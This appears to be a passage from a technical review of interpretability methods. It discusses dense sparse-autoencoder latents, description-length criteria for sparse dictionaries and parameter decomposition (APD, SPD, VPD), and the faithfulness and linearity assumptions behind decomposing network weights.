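A latent that is active on half of all tokens costs as much as 500 latents that are each active on 0.1%. A penalty on L0 controls the average frequency and ignores how unevenly the latents share it. Smith and colleagues therefore added a term that grows with the square of the frequency, which makes the penalty proportional to

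Σᵢ (pᵢ + pᵢ²/p₀)

where p₀ sets the frequency at which the second term starts to dominate. If p₀ is 0.1, the single dense latent costs 3.0 while the 500 rare ones together cost about 0.5.

Smith and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on a layer of Gemma 2 9B, and the new penalty removed most of the dense latents while making reconstruction only slightly worse. It also tended to improve automated interpretability scores when latents were weighted by how often they were active. But they were unsure whether removing dense latents was a good aim, because the penalty might split each one into several rarer latents that are just as hard to interpret.

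A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, which describes this penalty, suggested that the dense latents might be axes of dense subspaces or parts of common multidimensional features. Splitting them would then take the dictionary further from the model's own features, even if the scores went up. The researchers replied that this was plausible. In the circle example, four latents active on half of all inputs and 36 latents active on 6% describe the same feature, so using a penalty to produce the second dictionary isn't evidence that anything was wrong with the first. Suppressing dense latents has nevertheless become part of practice. The dictionaries in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a public release for Google's Gemma models, used a frequency penalty that prevented dense latents from forming.

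### Dense latents as features

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether dense latents come from the model or from how the autoencoder is trained. They trained an autoencoder on activations from layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. If the training procedure caused dense latents, they should have reappeared in other directions, but the new autoencoder had almost none. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents didn't have this effect. The result held for autoencoders with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

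They also offer a simpler explanation for the opposite pairs. A quantity that can be positive or negative needs one latent for each sign, so a pair represents a single line in the activation space, just as two pairs represented the axes of the circle. Most latents that are active on more than 30% of tokens have a close opposite. According to *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, dictionaries trained from different random starting points have dense latents that span the same subspace but differ individually. You would expect this if the model has a dense subspace and sparsity doesn't determine its axes.

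Some dense latents also have recognisable roles. In Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found latents that track the distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. They note that a model always needs this kind of information, for example to judge when a sentence is due to end. Other dense latents, in the last layers, promote next tokens that begin with a particular letter.

In the middle layers, some opposite pairs of latents seem to mark which of a text's current topics is active. One pair separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one side of such a pair and asked a language model to judge which side the resulting text resembled. For the pairs that responded best, the judge found 2–5% of cases unclear when it compared the resulting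 text with examples from the same text, but 53–80% when the examples came from other texts. So a latent like this may have a consistent role without a fixed topic, although Sun and colleagues can't rule out that it represents something general they failed to identify.

The mechanisms that use a dense feature may be dense too. Some of Sun and colleagues' dense latents, including 40% of those at layer 25, lie partly in directions that barely affect which token the model predicts. Removing certain ones changes how confident the model is, mostly through a normalisation step that runs on every token. Some subcomponents of the language model that VPD decomposed are also active almost all the time.

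Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) found similar evidence in a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents. It examined the ten densest latents and found plausible interpretations for six. Many concern basic properties of the text, such as commas, newlines and whether a sentence could end at that point. The researchers had expected feature splitting to break up any dense latent in a dictionary this large, but these ten stayed dense, so they suspect that all ten have some interpretable role. They found no opposite pairs and had no reason to expect any, because a transcoder's latents describe steps of computation, and opposite values of a feature needn't lead to opposite steps.

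Density alone doesn't prevent a dictionary from finding the right features either. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from five orthogonal features, each present on 40% of inputs, with one of them correlated with the other four. An autoencoder with an average L0 of 2, the true average number of features present, recovered all five. At an L0 of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each absorbed part of the first. When a dictionary is too sparse, mixing correlated features lets it reconstruct the activations better than the correct features would. Their dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B did best on a set of classification tasks at an L0 of around 200, whereas many public dictionaries use an L0 below 100.

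There is good evidence that at least some dense latents reflect dense features in the model, but the evidence for any particular latent is weaker. Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of many sparse features. The retraining test can't distinguish such a mixture from a single dense feature, because removing the subspace would remove either one. Sun and colleagues suggest that researchers need methods that don't assume sparse features, and name APD as one possibility.

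### Why neurons need not be sparse

The firing rate of about 20% among GPT-2's MLP neurons is compatible with both sparse features and sparse mechanisms, because neither kind of sparsity predicts how often neurons fire. A neuron usually takes part in many features, so it can be active often even if each feature is rare.

If mechanisms are sparse, the simplest version of the circuit construction does imply that few neurons are active at once. If the network of width 5,500 keeps five copies of each circuit neuron, a circuit of width 10 uses 50 neurons, and three running circuits use at most 150, or 2.7% of the layer. The share of active neurons in GPT-2 is several times higher, but this is evidence against only the simplest layout, in which a neuron blocks noise by being off.

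The pair of neurons mentioned earlier, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), can block noise while both neurons are on. Its output is 1 whether x is 3 or 3.1, and a later bias can subtract that 1. An idle circuit made of such pairs could therefore keep all of its neurons on without passing on any noise. This means we can infer little about how many circuits are running from the share of neurons that are active.

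The remaining prediction is that each circuit uses only a small share of the neurons. One of the researchers who corrected the construction has some early evidence for this from small trained networks. With a single computing layer, the trained circuits spread over many neurons. When she added noise to the inputs to imitate a deeper network, each circuit connected to only a few neurons. She describes the experiment as unfinished and thinks its squared-error loss was probably the wrong choice for encouraging superposition. Language models also have normalisation and attention, which might remove noise in other ways. The researchers haven't yet worked out whether circuits could then use more of the neurons.

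## Description length as a common measure for both decompositions

Counting active parts is not enough to choose between 4 latents and 36 for the same circle, or between ten rank-one components and a single rank-ten component. Description length, the number of bits needed to state something in an agreed code, can handle both cases because it depends on the size of each part as well as the number in use. Researchers have applied it to sparse dictionaries and to parameter decomposition, and both resulting criteria differ from plain sparsity.

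### What the sender and receiver share

The minimum description length principle, which Rissanen introduced in 1978, is a way of choosing between models of the same data. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) gives its two-part form:

L(data) = L(model) + L(data | model)

L(model) is the number of bits needed to describe the model, and L(data | model) is the number needed to describe the data to someone who already has the model. The best model has the smallest sum of the two. For example, if 1,000 measurements lie close to a straight line, a sender can transmit the line's slope and intercept, then each measurement's small distance from the line. A curve through every point leaves no distances to send, but it needs about 1,000 coefficients, and each coefficient takes more bits than a small distance.

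The sender and receiver must agree beforehand on a code, which is a rule for turning bits back into numbers. The code and anything else the receiver already has add no bits to the message, so a description length always depends on what the sender and receiver share.

The description length also depends on the code. Large neural networks seem to contradict the minimum description length principle if we encode every weight with the same number of bits, but *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes that they often compress very well. In prequential coding, the receiver trains a copy of the model on the data that has already arrived, so the model is never transmitted and the total length depends on the learning algorithm.

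### Counting bits for an activation

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse autoencoder as a code of this kind. The sender must convey a network's activations to within a chosen error. It transmits the dictionary once and then, for each activation, the strengths of the active latents. The receiver adds up the matching dictionary directions. The sender doesn't transmit the encoder, because the receiver doesn't use it.

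The dictionary has a fixed cost, while the cost of the strengths grows with the number of activations, so Ayonrinde and colleagues ignore the dictionary for large datasets. With D latents in the dictionary and B bits of precision for each strength, one activation then costs at most about

L0 × (B + log₂D)

The logarithm is the number of bits needed to identify a latent. Picking one entry from a list of 1,024, for example, takes 10 bits. A longer dictionary usually lowers L0, but each latent then takes more bits to identify.

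The table applies this formula to three descriptions of an activation in GPT-2, with 7 bits per strength.

| Description | L0 | Dictionary | Bits per activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The activation's own 768 numbers | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| A public sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 latents | 1,405 |
| One latent for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ latents | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for the last row, but that figure multiplies the 7 bits for the strength by the 1,999 bits for the name, and their formula adds them. With the correction, the autoencoder's description is still the shortest, but only 30% shorter than the sparsest one. As they acknowledge, the comparison also favours the autoencoder because it explains only 93% of the variance, while the other two descriptions are exact.

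They trained autoencoders of many widths on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to the same reconstruction error. They then rounded the strengths to about 5 bits, which hardly changed the error, and compared description lengths. Narrow dictionaries with a high L0 needed many bits because they transmit so many strengths, and their latents looked like small fragments of digits. Very wide dictionaries with a low L0 used most of their bits to name the active latents, which looked like whole digits copied from the data. The shortest code was in between, with latents that looked like pen strokes shared by several digits. Strokes are a sensible way to describe digits, but this is one simple dataset, and the researchers judged the latents by looking at a sample of them.

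### Why the shortest code is not the sparsest

The formula above charges the same for every name. A better code takes advantage of how often each latent is active. To signal whether a latent with frequency p is on, it needs an average of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This quantity, the entropy, is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls towards zero for latents that are almost always off or almost always on.

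Dense latents score much better under entropy than under L0. In the earlier comparison of one latent active on half of all tokens with 500 active on 0.1% each, encoding the strengths takes the same number of bits, but encoding which latents are on takes 1 bit per token for the dense latent and 5.7 bits for the rare ones combined. A frequency penalty like that of Smith and colleagues instead discourages dense latents.

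Ayonrinde and colleagues also use entropy to decide when feature splitting is worthwhile. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10% of inputs. A dictionary can have one latent for each feature, with both active when both features are present. Or it can have three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together, so that at most one is active. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activation equally well.

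| How often A and B occur together | Two latents: L0 | Two latents: bits | Three latents: L0 | Three latents: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| 8% of inputs | 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.12 | 0.69 |

Three latents always have the lower L0, so a sparsity penalty favours splitting in both rows. However, splitting shortens the description only when the two features occur together often enough.

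The two criteria also conflict for hierarchies. Suppose 20% of inputs mention an animal and 5% mention a bird. A latent for birds and a latent for all other animals are never active together, so L0 is 0.20, and signalling them takes 0.90 bits. The sender can instead signal whether there is an animal and, only if so, whether it is a bird. This raises L0 to 0.25 but reduces the message to 0.88 bits. The saving is small, but it arises because the code uses no bits to rule out birds when there is no animal, which a sparsity penalty can't take into account.

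### Counting bits for the mechanisms in use

APD applies the same reasoning to weights. Suppose a network's weights are the sum of C parameter components. On each input, every component has an attribution, an estimate of how much the network's output depends on that component. Braun and colleagues ask how many bits it takes to state these attributions.

When all C components are rank-one pieces of a single weight matrix, a dense code sends every attribution with α bits of precision, which takes Cα bits. A sparse code sends only the non-zero attributions and identifies the component for each, so it uses α + log₂C bits per active component. With 1,024 components and α = 8, the dense code takes 8,192 bits per input. If 20 components are active, the sparse code takes 20 × (8 + 10) = 360 bits. The sparse code is shorter as long as at most 455 components are active.

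So far this is the autoencoder's formula, with attributions in place of strengths. But components can also have higher rank and extend over several layers. A component of rank 2 is equivalent to two rank-one pieces that always act together. As separate components, the two pieces cost 2 × 18 = 36 bits whenever they are active. As one component they need only one name, so they cost 10 + 2 × 8 = 26 bits. The general cost on an input x is therefore

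L(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ(x) × (log₂C + αrᵢ)

where aᵢ(x) is 1 if component i is active and 0 otherwise, and rᵢ is its rank, added up over all the weight matrices it involves. Multiplying this out gives

L(x) = log₂C × Σᵢ aᵢ(x) + α × Σᵢ aᵢ(x)rᵢ

The sum after log₂C counts the active components, which minimality requires to be few. The sum after α adds up their ranks, which is one way to measure simplicity. Minimizing a single count of bits therefore covers two of APD's three requirements and determines how to trade one against the other.

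Braun and colleagues enforce faithfulness with a term separate from this count, the squared difference between the network's weights and the sum of the components. They call the whole expression an idealised loss because the number of active components and their ranks change in discrete steps. In practice, APD trains on smoother substitutes.

### When two components should become one

Most pairs of components act together on some inputs and separately on others. Take two rank-one components from the example. On an input that uses both, merging them saves 10 bits, the cost of a name. On an input that uses only one, merging wastes 8 bits, because the description now includes a unit of rank that the input doesn't need. Let f be the share of inputs that use both, out of those that use at least one. Merging shortens the total description when

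10f > 8(1 − f), which means f > 4/9

In general, the threshold is α/(α + log₂C). The table shows how it depends on α when there are 1,024 components.

| α | Both active, kept separate | Both active, merged | Merge if f is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 bits | 10 bits | 0% |
| 1 | 22 bits | 12 bits | 9% |
| 8 | 36 bits | 26 bits | 44% |
| 90 | 200 bits | 190 bits | 90% |

At α = 0, rank adds nothing to the description length. Any overlap justifies a merge, and the undivided network has the shortest description because a single component needs no bits for its name. As α goes to infinity, the threshold for merging approaches 100% and only rank-one components remain. Merging two components that are active on exactly the same inputs still saves 10 bits at any finite α, but this saving becomes negligible compared with the bits their ranks add.

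α entered the derivation as the precision of an attribution, but it mainly determines how finely the method divides the network. Braun and colleagues let the researcher choose its value, so two researchers who agree on everything about a network can still find different mechanisms in it if they choose different values.

The threshold also keeps some closely related components separate. Suppose one component is active on 1,000 inputs and another is active on 100 of those inputs. Both are active on only 10% of the inputs that use either, so they stay separate at α = 8. A code could save bits by specifying the rarer component only when the common one is active, as with birds and animals, but APD's code doesn't allow this.

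Merging directions into blocks can shorten descriptions of activations too. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries whose entries are blocks of several directions. The sparsity constraint limits how many blocks are active, but not how many directions an active block uses. At 8 bits per strength, specifying two directions and their strengths takes 44 bits if the directions are chosen separately from a list of 16,384, but 29 bits if they are chosen as one pair from a list of 8,192 pairs.

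They tested such dictionaries on DINOv3, an image model, and counted the bits needed to encode the strengths, the remaining error and a share of the dictionary. All three versions of the block dictionary described the activations in fewer bits than dictionaries of single directions did, and the concepts they found typically had two to four dimensions. On artificial data made from known curves and surfaces, the blocks recovered 93–97% of the variance of each curve or surface, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%. So description length can favor merging features as well as mechanisms, and a short description of activations needn't consist of one-dimensional features.

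### Costs that neither total includes

APD and the MDL-SAEs of Ayonrinde and colleagues both leave out the bits needed to describe the list of mechanisms or features itself. This is harmless for a dictionary of fixed size. The GPT-2 dictionary has 25,000 directions of 768 numbers each, which takes about 134 million bits at 7 bits per number. Spread over a billion activations, that is 0.13 bits per activation.

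But the size of the dictionary matters a great deal if it can grow with the data. Suppose a dictionary stores each of those billion activations as a separate entry. Naming an entry takes 30 bits, far fewer than the autoencoder's 1,405. Stating the entry takes another 5,376 bits, so the total is slightly worse than sending the activation directly. If we don't count the bits needed to state the dictionary, this one would seem to be the best explanation, even though it explains nothing.

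The same problem affects parameter components. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a spurious decomposition that has a separate low-rank component for every training input, chosen to give the right output on that input by itself. One further component, which never counts as active, makes the components sum to the network's weights. With a million inputs and a total rank of 4 per component, each input takes 20 + 4 × 8 = 52 bits, compared with 360 in the earlier example, even though the components have nothing to do with how the network works.

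Bushnaq and colleagues rule this out by requiring that any combination of unneeded components can be removed without changing the output. Including the list in the description length would also penalize this solution, because the list grows with the data. The short code therefore gives good mechanisms only when combined with another constraint.

Even a genuine decomposition needn't compress the weights. In the first matrix of each MLP, which has 768 × 3,072 weights, VPD starts with 3,072 rank-one subcomponents. Together they take 11.8 million numbers to write out, five times as many as the matrix contains. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must differ from it on at least one input. Parameter decomposition doesn't get around this limit, since it shortens the description of what the network uses on each input without shortening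 the description of the whole network.

Both codes also assume that every number needs the same precision, whichever latent or component it belongs to. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a frequently used component needs more precise weights, because an error in it affects more inputs. This is part of their motivation for VPD's frequency penalty.

### The same unit for different messages

A receiver with the dictionary can use the autoencoder's message to rebuild an activation without seeing the input. The message doesn't specify how the network computed that activation or what later layers do with it.

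APD's message identifies which weights the output depends on. A receiver who has the components and the input can run a reduced network, made only of the active components, and should get nearly the same output. A person can use the message to see which parts of the network to study for this input. The receiver doesn't need it to compute the output, because they could add up all the components and run the full network instead.

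Bushnaq and colleagues explain this by imagining two receivers. The first has the complete list of components and needs only the names of the active ones. The second has no list and wants to understand a single input, so the sender has to transmit the active matrices themselves. The naming term gives the length of the first message, and the rank term is proportional to the length of the second. On this reading, α is the weight placed on transmitting matrices rather than the precision of an attribution, and it reflects how much we care about explaining single inputs compared with explaining the whole dataset.

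If α were the actual number of bits needed to transmit a rank-one piece of a matrix, it would be very large. A rank-one piece of a 768-by-3,072 matrix consists of 3,840 numbers, which take 30,720 bits at 8 bits each. With 1,024 components and α = 30,720, two components would merge only if they were both active on more than 99.97% of the inputs that use either. Choosing a much lower value, such as 8, therefore expresses a preference about how finely to divide the network, and a total that includes it is no longer strictly a count of transmitted bits.

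In the five-feature toy network, describing one active feature takes log₂5 + 8, or about 10.3, bits if each strength has 8 bits of precision. Describing one active component takes the same number of bits if α is 8. The two totals agree because each feature has its own rank-one mechanism.

They give different results for the layer that applies the same rotation to every input. Suppose the layer has 512 dimensions, and a transcoder describes it with 16,384 latents, of which 20 are active at a time. If each active latent takes 14 bits to identify and 8 bits to record its strength, the transcoder's description takes 20 × (8 + 14) = 440 bits per input. Decomposing the weights gives a single component of rank 512, which takes no bits to identify but 8 × 512 = 4,096 bits to describe. The transcoder's description is therefore about nine times shorter.

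But the same component is active on every input, so a receiver who has it learns nothing new from those 4,096 bits. If we instead count the bits needed to write out the transcoder's directions and the rotation matrix, the directions take about 134 million and the matrix takes 2.1 million, so the description in terms of weights is now 64 times shorter. The sizes in this example are invented, but the reversal shows that a shared unit isn't enough to make the totals comparable.

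A fair comparison would require both descriptions to reproduce the same thing, to the same accuracy, for a receiver with the same starting information. The totals would also have to include the bits needed to specify the lists and to correct any remaining error. Fel and colleagues' count comes close to this for activations, but it doesn't cover the weights.

### Which description should be short

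Even a fair comparison could measure the wrong thing. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that researchers ultimately want short descriptions of a network's computation, meaning the nonlinear transformations it applies to its inputs and hidden activations. Sparse dictionaries instead shorten the description of the activations, and VPD shortens the description of the weights in use. Bushnaq and colleagues call the length of the weight description "merely a proxy measure" for the description length of the computation, and say they have no reason to believe their particular proxies are the best ones.

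One rank-one piece can take part in a much more complicated computation than another, even though both count for the same 18 bits in the earlier example. A rank-one piece of an MLP's first matrix reads one direction of the activation, but it can write to a single neuron or to all 3,072. If it writes to one neuron, that neuron's output is a line with at most one bend. If it writes to all of them, the neurons can switch on at different points and together produce a curve with thousands of bends. Bushnaq and colleagues write that the field has no principled, general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

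APD's code also leaves out how the active components affect one another. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a description length that includes this. It adds the description length of each part to that of a diagram showing how the parts connect. Dividing a part into simpler ones shortens the descriptions of the parts but makes the diagram larger, so beyond some point further division no longer reduces the total. Their framework is theoretical, and they leave its use in practical tools to future work.

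### Short descriptions may still be hard to understand

There is a philosophical argument for expecting short descriptions to help us understand. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) draws on Wilkenfeld's 2019 account, in which we understand a phenomenon if we have an explanation that compresses our observations of it. The explanation should let us reproduce those observations or predict new ones. Purely random data contains no regularities, so we can't compress or understand it.

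One objection is that a computer can compress a file without anyone understanding its contents. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) replies that even file compression is sensitive to some kind of structure, but accepts that "compression alone underdetermines what is understood". A program may compress a text file by using patterns in spelling, without telling us anything about the subject of the text. The Apollo Research essay raised a similar concern about activations.

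In addition to description length, Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore require independent additivity, which means that a person can understand each latent separately and then add up the explanations. Without this property, someone studying a dictionary of 25,000 latents might have to consider 312 million pairs. Decoders that add up directions satisfy the requirement, but nonlinear decoders don't, even if they give a shorter code. Parameter components don't necessarily satisfy it, because although they add up as weights, ReLUs and attention can make the combined effect of two components differ from the sum of their separate effects.

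Additivity doesn't ensure that each latent represents a single concept. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) examines this using artificial activations made from known, perpendicular concepts. Its measure of description length is L0, which leaves out the length of the dictionary.

If every latent represents exactly one concept, each concept present in an input adds 1 to L0 if the dictionary includes it and 1 to the squared error if it doesn't. The average L0 and the average error therefore add up to the average number of concepts present. A latent for a combination of concepts can lower this total on inputs where they occur together, because it reconstructs several concepts while adding only 1 to L0. Mencattini and colleagues prove that if the best dictionary at a given L0 mixes concepts, any unmixed dictionary that reconstructs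 at least as well must have a higher L0. Their proof relies on simplified dictionaries, but in their experiments on artificial data, penalising mixtures also led to a higher L0 or a larger error.

Counting bits instead of active latents reduces the pressure to mix concepts but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example, a latent for A and B together gave the shorter code when the two features often occurred together. Whether this is a fault depends on what the network does with the combination, which we can't tell from the activations alone. If the network has a mechanism that responds only to both features together, a latent for the pair is informative.

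Gauderis and colleagues add the bits needed to describe a network's parts to the bits needed to interpret them, which depend on the reader. A shorter decomposition is an improvement only if it saves at least as many bits as it adds in interpretation. They show that compression always meets this condition if the code assigns shorter descriptions to parts that are easier to interpret. But researchers would need to know which parts people find easy to interpret before they could design such a code.

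*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, likewise treats brevity as a proxy and holds that only evaluation with people can measure interpretability. Automatic tests are not yet a reliable substitute. Mencattini and colleagues checked widely used measures on dictionaries for Gemma and GPT-2, and none clearly behaved as a measure of mixed concepts should. Scores that rely on a language model's explanations of the latents were among the most resource-intensive measures, but did worse than much simpler ones.

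## Faithfulness: parts that sum to the network's weights

A decomposition can have a short description and still describe the wrong network. To prevent this, parameter decomposition requires the components to add up to the original weights, a condition called faithfulness. Braun and colleagues reason that training forms a network's mechanisms by repeatedly adjusting one long vector of weights, so it is natural to look for the mechanisms among vectors of the same kind. The full vector does everything the network does, a vector of zeros does nothing, and a mechanism should lie somewhere in between.

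### Two ways to enforce the sum

APD trains its components to reduce the mean squared difference between their sum and the original weights. If the network has N weights, θⱼ is one of them, and Pᵢⱼ is component i's contribution to it, the faithfulness loss is

L = (1/N) Σⱼ (θⱼ − Σᵢ Pᵢⱼ)²

A component's entries can have either sign, so contributions of 1.2 and −0.5 add up to a weight of 0.7 with no error. Training makes this loss small but rarely zero, so the sum is only approximate. APD doesn't decompose the biases but instead treats them as one extra component that is active on every input.

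Each APD component is as long as the network's whole list of weights, so a thousand components can need as much memory as a thousand copies of the network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the paper that introduced SPD, lists this among the main obstacles to using APD in practice. SPD and VPD instead split each weight matrix W into rank-one subcomponents uᵢvᵢᵀ, which take much less space. VPD then defines a remainder for each matrix:

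Δ = W − Σᵢ uᵢvᵢᵀ

Adding the remainder Δ to the subcomponents gives exactly W. This would be true even of random subcomponents, so it doesn't constrain them by itself. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add two conditions. They penalize the mean square of Δ's entries to keep it small, and they always treat Δ as unneeded, so removing any fraction of it should leave the output unchanged on every input.

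The second condition should be enough in theory, but training doesn't enforce it perfectly, and Δ can have any rank, so it could perform complicated computations that a rank-one subcomponent could not. In the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, leaving out Δ raises the prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.72.

In a more recent variant, *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey look only for the components that process chosen inputs, which can be as narrow as a single prompt. The leftover part is one high-rank component that handles all other data. This avoids decomposing the whole network, but the high-rank component is needed on most inputs and remains unexplained.

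### Matching the weights as well as the outputs

Interpretability researchers often use "faithful" in a different sense, to describe a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour on some task while the rest of the network is disabled. Braun and colleagues point out that their own criterion is stricter, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output. The network still computes in the same way after this change, whereas a lookup table could match its outputs without sharing any of the computation.

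A sparse dictionary reconstructs activations rather than the network's weights, so its latents don't have to correspond to the weights and there can be any number of them, which allows feature splitting.

A layer that copies a two-dimensional activation unchanged shows how the sum prevents this. Its weight matrix is the identity matrix, I. We could try to describe it with 36 directions spaced evenly around a circle, like the latents in the earlier example. Each direction v gives a rank-one piece vvᵀ, and the piece whose direction is nearest to an input reproduces that input to within 9%. A transcoder can work this way because each latent has its own ReLU, which can switch it off when the input points elsewhere.

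The layer has no such ReLUs. The 36 pieces add up to 18I, so running them all gives 18 times the correct output. Dividing every piece by 18 corrects the sum, but then the nearest piece alone gives only about an eighteenth of the correct output. The pieces for two perpendicular directions add up to I, and both are needed on almost every input, so they belong together as one component of rank two. Adding more components can't make this description sparser.

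Bushnaq and colleagues argue more generally that the decomposition can't use any operation that the network's architecture lacks, because every combination of parameter components is a possible setting of the original network's weights. A transcoder is usually much wider than the layer it replaces and often has a different nonlinearity, so it can perform computations that the layer could not. To choose a suitable replacement, they argue, researchers need a fairly clear idea beforehand of the form of the computation they are trying to discover.

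A decomposition can find many mechanisms even if they must sum to the network's weights. A matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns has 2.4 million entries, and it can be a sum of thousands of linearly independent rank-one pieces even though its own rank is at most 768. In the discussion of Apollo Research's announcement of APD, one of the method's developers argued that a network can't have more independent mechanisms than weights, so the requirement shouldn't exclude any real ones.

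Some methods decompose weights without requiring the parts to sum to the originals. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) looks for directions in weight space that can reconstruct gradients, using only a few directions for each input. A gradient describes how a measure of the output would respond to a small change in each weight. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), which extends SPD, contrasts this with reconstructing the weights themselves. Directions found from gradients show which weight changes would affect the output measure, but they needn't sum to the network's weights.

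### A correct sum of the wrong parts

Braun and colleagues give a counterexample to show that the sum isn't enough. Take several expert networks, each trained separately for one of the tasks that the original network can do. They have the same architecture as the original but needn't resemble it inside. Make each expert's weights a component, then add one last component:

P_last = θ − (sum of all the experts)

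Suppose a particular weight is 0.7 in the original network and 2.0, −1.5 and 3.0 in three experts. The experts' values add up to 3.5, so the last component contributes −2.8. Doing this for every weight makes the faithfulness loss exactly zero. On any input, the expert for that input's task gives the right output by itself, so only one component needs to be active. The last component is never active, so it can be extremely complicated without adding to APD's simplicity term, which counts only active components.

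Like the earlier decomposition with one component per training input, this one is sparse and sums to the right weights, but we learn nothing from it about the original network. Its last component has the same formula as VPD's Δ, but the two behave differently when we remove only part of that component or switch on some of the others.

For example, suppose we keep the circle's 36 full-sized pieces and add a 37th component, −17I, which brings the sum back to I. An input along one of the 36 directions then gives the following outputs.

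| Components switched on | Output, as a multiple of the correct one |
|---|---|
| All 37 | 1 |
| The matching piece only | 1 |
| The 36 pieces, without −17I | 18 |
| The matching piece and half of −17I | −7.5 |
| The matching piece and all of −17I | −16 |

The first two rows are correct, but a simple test would check only those. The other rows show that the supposedly unneeded components have large effects, which happen to cancel when all of them are present.

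### Removing unneeded parts in any combination

Braun and colleagues therefore require the output to stay the same along every path from the full network to the reduced one, as long as no component is turned back up. Bushnaq and colleagues call the corresponding requirement in VPD mechanistic faithfulness. On each input, removing any combination of the unneeded components, fully or partly, should not change the output.

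To state this exactly, give each component i a causal importance gᵢ between 0 and 1, which says how far the input needs it. Then multiply the component by

mᵢ = gᵢ + (1 − gᵢ)rᵢ

where rᵢ can be any number from 0 to 1. A component with gᵢ = 1 always stays at full strength, and one with gᵢ = 0 can have any strength. The network with weights Σᵢ mᵢPᵢ must give approximately the original output for every choice of the rᵢ. If 980 components are unneeded, simply switching each one fully on or off gives 2⁹⁸⁰ combinations, so training methods can only estimate or sample whether the condition holds.

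Under this stricter test, two components that cancel each other both count as needed, even if removing them together has no effect. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that many subnetworks found by other methods would fail the test. Those methods learn which parts of a network to switch off for a task, then check the output only with exactly those parts off.

The requirement also limits how much of the computation can happen in choosing the components. In the circle example, choosing the right one of 36 pieces is most of the computation. The Apollo developer argued that researchers can make the function that chooses components as powerful as they like, because the output must also be right when other components are on.

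Explanations of single inputs can then be combined. Suppose one input needs components 1 and 4, and another needs 4 and 9. A network made of components 1, 4 and 9 should give the right output on both, because it adds only one component that each input doesn't need. Separate experts don't have this property, because adding the weights of two unrelated networks generally produces a network that can do neither task.

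Taken literally, though, the requirement can reject good decompositions. In the theory of circuits in superposition, every idle circuit adds a little noise to the running ones. Suppose 1,000 idle circuits each shift some value by the same small amount, up or down at random. Most of the noise cancels, so the total shift is typically about 32 times that amount. Removing only the circuits that shift the value down leaves a total of about 500 times that amount, roughly 16 times as large as before, which could easily change the output.

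Bushnaq and colleagues want to catch combinations of removals that cause errors on many inputs, and to ignore ones tuned to the noise on a single input, so that not all those circuits count as needed. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how strict the test should be. They suggest considering which removals a researcher might realistically make, such as deleting a model's knowledge of biology, and requiring that those don't affect the model's output on unrelated inputs.

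### Whether mechanisms really add up

Parameter decomposition can recover a network's mechanisms only if they add in weight space, so that unneeded ones can be subtracted without disturbing the rest. Braun and colleagues call this the assumption of parameter linearity. It is stronger than assuming that a network has separable mechanisms. If a network has mechanisms A, B and C, one weight vector might perform only A and B, another only B and C, and so on, without any of these being a sum of simpler vectors. Describing 30 such mechanisms could take about a billion weight vectors, one for each combination, whereas 30 are enough if the mechanisms add.

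The main support for this assumption is theoretical. Bushnaq and Mendel's construction satisfies it, since removing idle circuits from the sum changes the output by no more than about the noise level. In an online discussion of *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, one of the researchers behind this framework reported trying and failing to find a general framework in which the circuits' weights don't sum to the network's weights. That is a reason to take the assumption seriously, but trained networks may use arrangements nobody has thought of.

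Task arithmetic also provides some indirect evidence. Researchers fine-tune a model, subtract the original weights from the new ones, and add the difference to other models to transfer a skill. In the discussion of their announcement, APD's developers agreed that such results suggest weights combine linearly. However, these are differences between two models, and being able to add them doesn't mean that the original model is itself a sum of mechanisms.

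Nonlinearities are the main reason for doubt. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 1 from mechanism A and −0.6 from mechanism B. It outputs 0.4, but removing B raises this to 1. Unless something downstream corrects the difference, B counts as needed, even on inputs that have nothing to do with its usual role. The circuit construction's layout keeps such interference rare and weak, but a trained network's layout might not.

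If the assumption fails, most components would be needed on most inputs, or removing the ones counted as unneeded would change the output. Checking the sum can't detect this, because adding a remainder makes any set of components sum exactly to the weights. Passing the removal test isn't enough either, because any decomposition passes if every component counts as needed.

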